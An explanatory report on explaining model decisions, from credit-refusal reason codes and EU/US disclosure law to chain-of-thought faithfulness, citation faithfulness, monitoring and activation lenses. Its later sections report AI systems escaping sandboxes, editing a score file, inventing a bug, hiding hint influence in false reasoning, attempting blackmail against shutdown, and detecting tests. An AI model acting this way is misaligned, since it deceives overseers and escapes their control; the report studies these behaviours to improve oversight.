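Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd about the jump. One commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues tested, yet rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

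Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant in the display for a single prediction, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. Some participants saw displays with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model but were about as willing to deploy it as the other participants.

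Participants who saw the additive model's curves answered more questions correctly than those who saw SHAP values, and found the task less demanding. This favours readable models, although the design of the displays may explain part of the difference. Each person had only a short tutorial and one session, so daily users might do better. Participants with more machine learning experience read the displays more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The bank could run a similar test on its own analysts by planting a fault in a copy of its data and seeing who finds it.

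## What must people be told about a decision a model made about them?

What a lender must tell a refused loan applicant depends on where she lives. In the US, the lender must give her its main reasons for the refusal. In the European Union, she can ask how the lender used her data to reach the decision. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the model's role in the decision, though she probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

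### The reasons a US lender must give

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, the lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

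The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, explains the details in an official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender must disclose the principal reasons. There is no fixed number, but more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if it would look odd to her. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

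If the decision has several stages, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. A lender that automatically rejects anyone with a past bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy as the reason. If the model's score is borderline and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to disclose that it used outside information, such as a credit report. If it used a credit score, it must also give the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors can't replace the ECOA reasons, because they explain the credit score rather than the lender's decision.

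### The guidance that the CFPB withdrew

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders they had to give specific reasons even when they used complex algorithms. A second circular, in 2023, warned them not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it didn't describe the real one. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with a circular on algorithmic scores in hiring, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

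The underlying duties remain, and the commentary still requires accurate reasons with no exception for complex models, so a lender that can't identify its reasons can't comply. But applicants can no longer cite a current, direct statement of this from the bureau. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, counts 67 documents in the withdrawal notice and points out that the bureau gave a general policy against issuing guidance as its reason and didn't question their content.

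### From attributions to reason codes

Lenders usually keep a list of standard reasons, each with a code. To choose among them, a lender can rank the feature attributions for an applicant, group the related ones, and match each group to a reason on the list.

Suppose the imaginary bank's model now uses eight facts. As before, the average predicted risk is 0.20, the applicant's is 0.30, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.25. Her Shapley values divide the 0.10 difference among the facts as follows.

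| Fact | Contribution to her predicted risk | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of missed payments | +0.060 | Payment history |
| Time since the last missed payment | +0.050 | Payment history |
| Share of card limit used | +0.045 | Card use |
| Time at current address | +0.035 | Residence |
| Total debt | +0.025 | Debt |
| Monthly debt payments | +0.025 | Debt |
| Age of oldest account | −0.065 | None |
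| Income | −0.075 | None |

If the bank reported the top four facts, two of its reasons would be about missed payments and none about debt. After grouping, payment history comes first with 0.110, followed by debt with 0.050, card use with 0.045 and residence with 0.035. Income and the age of her oldest account lowered her risk, so they can't be reasons for refusing her.

Groups that are too broad can hide a reason. If the bank grouped the age of her oldest account with her missed payments, the group's total would fall from 0.110 to 0.045 and debt would become the main reason, even though the missed payments counted just as much against her.

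The last step is to choose the wording. For the debt group, "total debt and monthly payments" would be more accurate than "excessive obligations in relation to income", the phrase in the regulation's sample form. This applicant's income counted in her favour, and the model may not compare her debts with it at all. Lenders are free to write their own forms.

### Which comparison decides the ranking

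Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for choosing reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable ones, which suit scorecards that give an applicant points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, it reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

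The two methods can give different answers. Suppose she gets 40 points for payment history, where the average is 50 for borderline applicants and 75 for all applicants. She gets 20 points for card use, where the averages are 38 and 45. Her biggest shortfall is in card use when she is compared with borderline applicants (18 points, versus 10 for payment history), but in payment history when she is compared with all applicants (35 points, versus 25 for card use). Two banks with the same scorecard could therefore lawfully give her different main reasons.

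Any Shapley value requires the same choice of baseline. For a scorecard that only adds up points, Shapley values can reproduce these shortfalls exactly, but in a model with interactions, a factor has no separate score to compare. The commentary also accepts methods whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the first two. It doesn't mention Shapley values, so a lender with a complex model has to argue that its Shapley values meet this standard.

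### Accurate reasons that don't help

The applicant's letter might list payment history, debt, card use and length of residence. All four would be accurate, but she might still not know what to do.

She can't tell from "length of residence" whether her time at her address is too short or too long. If she guesses correctly that it is too short, she can only wait. She can't undo a missed payment either. If 5,000 dollars more income would have got her the loan, as in the earlier example, the letter won't include that.

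A reason can also describe the model's input accurately when the input is wrong. If a loan company wrongly reported a missed payment, "payment history" is the true reason for the refusal. An applicant who has never missed a payment may realize something is wrong, but the phrase doesn't identify the account. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is more useful here because it requires the lender to notify her that it used a credit report, so she knows where to look for the mistake.

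### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to the personal data that an organization holds about them. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects.

A credit score can itself count as such a decision, even if another company signs or refuses the contract, as long as that company "draws strongly" on the score. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this follows from an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA.

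In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on how much a person must be told about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. She asked for an explanation and received information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. Dun & Bradstreet said only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

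The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data, and that the explanation had to let her understand which data it used. The company had to explain its method even if it was complicated. Sending her the formula or a detailed account of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the score behind the refusal differed from the one she was shown, the company also had to explain the difference.

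The explanation is meant to let people use their other rights. After many automated decisions, they can give their own view, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result, but they would have little basis for contesting it without knowing the reasons.

The Court added that a national court could accept information about how much different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The bank might tell its applicant, "We calculated your risk of default from the eight facts below. Yours was 30%, and our limit is 25%. With one fewer missed payment, it would have been 22%." The list of facts matters because a counterfactual alone may mention only one of them.

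### The trade-secret objection

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its trade secrets allowed it to withhold further information. A scoring company has some reason to worry, because competitors could copy a published formula and applicants could learn to manipulate their scores. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret.

The CJEU rejected a general exclusion for trade secrets. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. Because applicants have no right to the full algorithm, many explanations won't reveal protected information.

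Applicants therefore depend on others to check whether an explanation is true. The expert in CK's case thought she would need the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court didn't give her a right to all of this. An authority could examine it for her, but that takes persistence. An Austrian court found in her favour in October 2019, but in February 2025 the parties were still arguing about what she should receive.

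### Does the Omnibus delay the AI Act's right?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. These include systems for assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and choosing whom to hire, promote or dismiss. The right applies if the person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

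Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 also covers decisions a loan officer makes based on a score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it should mainly affect decisions that people and models make together.

The Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed most duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which still has the general start date of 2 August 2026, so the Omnibus, on its wording, does not delay it.

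Its practical effect is probably different. One reason is that Article 6(2), which classifies these systems as high-risk, is in the delayed part, although arguably this doesn't matter because Article 86 refers directly to the list of systems, which already exists. The stronger reason is Article 111(2), which exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the delayed chapter starts to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A scoring model in use in late 2026 therefore seems exempt until at least December 2027, and possibly for much longer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

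Courts could read these provisions differently, but for now an applicant has a much firmer claim under the GDPR when a computer refuses them without human involvement.

### What attributions and counterfactuals can supply

| Law | What the applicant must learn | What attribution supplies | What a counterfactual supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA | The principal reasons for the refusal | A ranking of the factors | Possible changes, which may not involve the principal reasons |
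| GDPR, Article 15 | How the lender used her data to reach the result | The effect of each fact on her score | How different data would have changed the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The model's role and the main elements of the decision | The main factors behind the score | How a different score might have changed the decision |

Both methods describe the model, so neither can show what a loan officer did with the score. To explain the model's role, the bank needs a record of who saw the score, what else they considered and whether they could overrule it. The methods also don't show where a fact came from, which an applicant needs to know to correct a mistake.

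### Do explanations help the people who receive them?

There is little direct evidence on whether an explanation helps someone overturn a wrong decision. Experiments have mostly tested whether people learn from explanations or change their behaviour.

In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2023), Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer had people play a game in which they chose plants to feed aliens. Players who received counterfactual feedback, which told them what choice would have produced a better result, did better than players who received no explanation. This suggests that counterfactuals can help people work out how an unfamiliar model behaves. However, the players could change every input and try again at once, which loan applicants usually can't do.

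*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports a field experiment with more than 400,000 people who had student loans. Those who received messages saying they could view their credit score were later less likely to have overdue accounts, and their scores rose slightly. The experiment tested access to a score, not reasons for a refusal, so it can't show whether better reason codes would have a similar effect.

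### Do they help human reviewers?

An applicant who asks for human intervention depends on the reviewer to notice when the model is wrong. The reviewer may also see the model's explanation, but there is only weak evidence that this helps. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, and explanations made no significant difference.

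Explanations can change how often people follow a model without helping them judge when to follow it. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2024), participants predicted people's occupations from short biographies with a model's help. When the explanations highlighted words related to gender, participants considered the model less fair and overruled it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

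*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on diagnoses. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 when the clinicians also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The difference between the last two drops could be due to chance, so the explanations didn't reliably protect the clinicians from a biased model.

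Simple models don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with a model that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer of the model's wrong answers if the explanation made the route easy to check.

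A loan officer may have to wait years to learn whether a predicted default happens, but can check the facts behind the prediction now. If the explanation lists a missed payment as the main factor, the officer can ask the applicant for her bank statement and see whether she paid.

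## What can be explained about a language model's answer?

The credit score could be explained by ranking eight facts, but there is no such list of facts to rank when the bank's assistant transfers 12,000 dollars instead of 120. The bank can look for an explanation in several places, and each provides different evidence.

| Explanation | What it rests on | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Stored prompts, documents and tool calls | Live products and audits before release |
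| Citations | Links the model or its software adds to an answer | Live products |
| Chain of thought | Text the model writes before its answer | Live products and audits before release |
| Internal explanations | The model's activations | Audits before release and research |

### Records

Suppose the log shows that the electricity bill listed "120.00" and the assistant's tool call contained 12000. The bank now knows the error arose in the model, not in the bill or the payment system. But the model may have dropped the decimal point or converted dollars to cents, and the log would look the same in both cases.

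The bank can investigate by running the request again with a bill that says "120". A model that drops decimal points would now write 120, while one that converts to cents would still write 12000. The bank should repeat the test several times, because the model's output can vary. The bank also needs a log of everything that affected the original answer, including the model version, the system prompt, the settings and the documents as they were when the model gave the answer.

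Developers can use old logs to test new safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and later breached Hugging Face's systems. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI already knew about this incident before the test, so the result doesn't show how well the system would detect a new kind of attack.

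### Citations

If a customer asks about fees for foreign payments, the assistant can cite the bank's price list. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer and marks which passage supports each sentence. Anthropic's Citations API returns the exact position of the supporting text in the source.

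Models sometimes cite web pages that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that two deep research agents, which run many searches to write one long report, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited. Eight models with ordinary web search invented 4.8%. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) puts invented citations at only 1% to 2% for chatbots, which mostly cite pages their search returned.

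A more common problem is a cited page that exists but doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer research questions, then retrieved the pages the models cited. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

More searching reduced the share of claims that the models' citations supported. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures may somewhat understate support, because a language model judged it and the method treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, even if the citation was meant only for the last one.

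A 2025 study found similar problems in answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and DW reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) reports that Gemini did worst, with significant issues of some kind in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

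### Citing a source the model didn't use

A cited page may support a claim without having influenced the answer, because the model may have answered from what it learned in training and then attached a passage that fits. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the document causally influenced the statement.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a small Qwen model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. When they pasted four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

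This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. But they measured how often pasted words can attract a citation, which may differ from how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. They also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers, and none cited more faithfully.

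In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, such as a date, with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages and repeated the question. A model that relies on the passages should give the false value, while one that relies on its training should give the original. Six small open models gave the original value for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify. For the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these answers still included a citation.

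The result depends on how far the new date is from the original. For one Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the new date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Some of these answers may therefore be reactions to an implausible document, so the rate could be lower with unaltered documents.

Hosts often check citations with a program that judges whether a passage supports a sentence. In this test, such programs did no better than chance at recognizing answers that came from the model's training. The task should have been easy, because the altered passages contradicted those answers. It is harder with unaltered passages, which can agree with an answer they didn't influence.

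Abbas and colleagues compared how probable the disputed word was with and without the documents. This method gave an answer that came from training the more suspicious score about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing one passage at a time, much as feature attribution does with an applicant's data, did this only 54% to 67% of the time. The researchers consider neither method accurate enough to act on.

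### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

The chain of thought might show whether the assistant converted the bill to cents. Open models usually return this text in full, while OpenAI and Anthropic have generally shown customers a summary. A summary can leave out the step that mattered, and even the full text may not include it.

Researchers use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches from B to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

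Anthropic's researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The models often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer instead.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced a model's answer, the reasoning mentioned it between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. The reasoning was least likely to mention hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or gave the user's opinion (53.9%).

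A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress this information when they answer. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a customer who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

An explanation that leaves out a hint isn't necessarily false in the rest of its reasoning. The hint might lead a model to consider answer C first and find a good argument for it, and the model could then choose C because of that argument. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava applied other measures of faithfulness to explanations that had failed the hint test, and for some models these measures rated more than half as faithful (Exame, *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas*, 2026).

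*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests the reasoning text more directly by inserting errors and checking whether they affect what the model writes next. If the model reaches the same answer despite the errors, the text probably didn't determine it. The paper finds that the text's role depends on the task's difficulty.

### Programs that read the reasoning

A chain of thought can be incomplete and still help a monitor. If an agent writes that it will delete the logs to hide a mistake, a monitor can flag the plan even if the agent doesn't mention every influence on that decision. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can identify aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

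OpenAI's monitoring has several layers. Probes first check the model's activations, then reviewer models read its reasoning and tool calls. Other agents can study the full transcript and decide whether a person should intervene. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today doesn't say which layer detected it, so it isn't clear how much the reasoning text helped.

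The UK's AI Security Institute found a case in which seeing a model's reasoning made a monitor worse at detecting violations. In a simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI's report on the model gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop in detection. The reasoning may have made the violations seem justified, or closely related models may have similar blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

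In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems they had missed when reading only the actions. A host could get some of both benefits by running the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and acting if either run raises a flag. In the institute's simulation, this would have missed at most the 19% that the first run missed. But the false alarms would add up, and the host would pay for two runs.

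Monitoring may become harder as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported, as reassuring, that models had little control over what their reasoning contained. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked at possible causes. Better base models and some architecture changes let models do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

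### Translating activations into words

Researchers can also look for an explanation in the activations, which don't depend on what the model writes. A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations *h* as a sum of features:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each feature has a fixed direction *d*ᵢ and a strength *f*ᵢ (zero or more), and *b* is a constant. Training makes the sum close to *h* while keeping most strengths at zero. People or language models then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, for example "mentions of electricity bills". Naming the features takes a lot of work, and any part of *h* that the sum doesn't reproduce stays unexplained.

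An attribution graph shows how features affect each other on one prompt. Roughly, the strength of the arrow from feature *i* to a later feature *j* is

*f*ᵢ × (change in *f*ⱼ per unit of *f*ᵢ).

Such a graph can show which features contributed to an answer. But it covers only one prompt, so a different bill would need a new graph.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a cheaper method called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to write, now or later. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activations affect the last layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix *J*. The score of every word is then

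softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*)),

where norm rescales the activations, *W* is the matrix that the model itself uses to score possible next tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because *J* is an average over many prompts, the list can include concepts that never appear in the model's answer.

### A worked case: the spider

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens listed it at the middle layers. This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then recalled its number of legs.

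The word could also have been a by-product with no effect on the answer, so they intervened. Each word has its own direction *v* in the activations. If *a* is the amount of "spider" present and *b* the amount of "ant", they exchanged the two amounts and left everything else alone:

*h* ← *h* + (*b* − *a*)*v*(spider) + (*a* − *b*)*v*(ant).

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.2, this removes 2.8 units of "spider" and adds 2.8 of "ant". After the exchange, Claude answered 6, the number of legs on an ant.

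The direction for "ant" might already contain some of the answer "6", in which case the model wouldn't need the intermediate step. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. The animal swap had to happen earlier in the model than the answer swap, typically by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the answer.

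On 50 prompts of this kind, the exchange produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. One likely reason for the failures is that the lens has only one direction per token, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to name.

The directions that the lens identifies, called the J-space, account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer. But Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that removing the J-space's most active contents reduced multi-step reasoning to near zero, while the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

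The lens is less informative about routine tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French but still wrote Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens also gives a list of words without showing how they relate, and it doesn't explain how "spider" got there.

### Internal explanations in audits

Anthropic applied the lens to cases from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false numbers, the lens listed "manipulation". In another, the model failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one, and the lens listed "panic" and then "fake". Gurnee and colleagues also examined a case from the system card for Opus 4.5, the report Anthropic published with that model. The model had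 ignored some fabricated search results without comment, and the lens listed "fake" and "injection" while it read them.

The lens can also help show whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails that would let it blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens listed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs and declined in the rest, so recognizing the test explains only part of its good behaviour.

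This matters for other audits because models may recognize tests more often than real work. In one OpenAI study, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined, according to Exame.

The documented uses of activations in live products are mostly probes, which detect a problem without explaining it. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so a host could use it to flag conversations for review, but they don't report using it on customers' traffic. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares the words from the lens with the written reasoning steps to tell whether the reasoning is faithful, but this method is still at the research stage.

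### Is an incomplete explanation good enough?

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring a model's reasoning alongside other oversight methods. They accept that the monitor will miss some misbehaviour, but still recommend it because every known method of oversight is imperfect. They also warn that such monitoring may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

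Critics worry that developers will depend on monitoring for too long. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year monitoring very probably won't be able to do its current job. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that more capable AI must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize it. OpenAI has a lot at stake because it calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

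Some of the disagreement is about future models. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts objected to OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra. Looped Transformers send activations through the same layers repeatedly, so they can reason more before they write anything. The experts were less concerned about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

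An incomplete explanation from a present model can give an overseer good reason to investigate a problem, but little reason to rule one out. Suppose hints influence half of a model's answers, and its reasoning never mentions a hint that had no influence. Any mention then proves influence. But if the reasoning mentions only 25% of influential hints, an answer whose reasoning mentions no hint still has a 43% chance of being influenced, not much below the original 50%. If the reasoning mentions 89.9% of them, the chance falls to 9%.

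Internal explanations have the same limitation. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens a useful addition to audits but not sufficient alone. A harmful behaviour that a model has practised enough might bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish text does. OpenAI describes monitoring as an extra layer of protection and says auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. The industry would first have to agree on how to measure monitorability. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, even on the narrower question of whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint.
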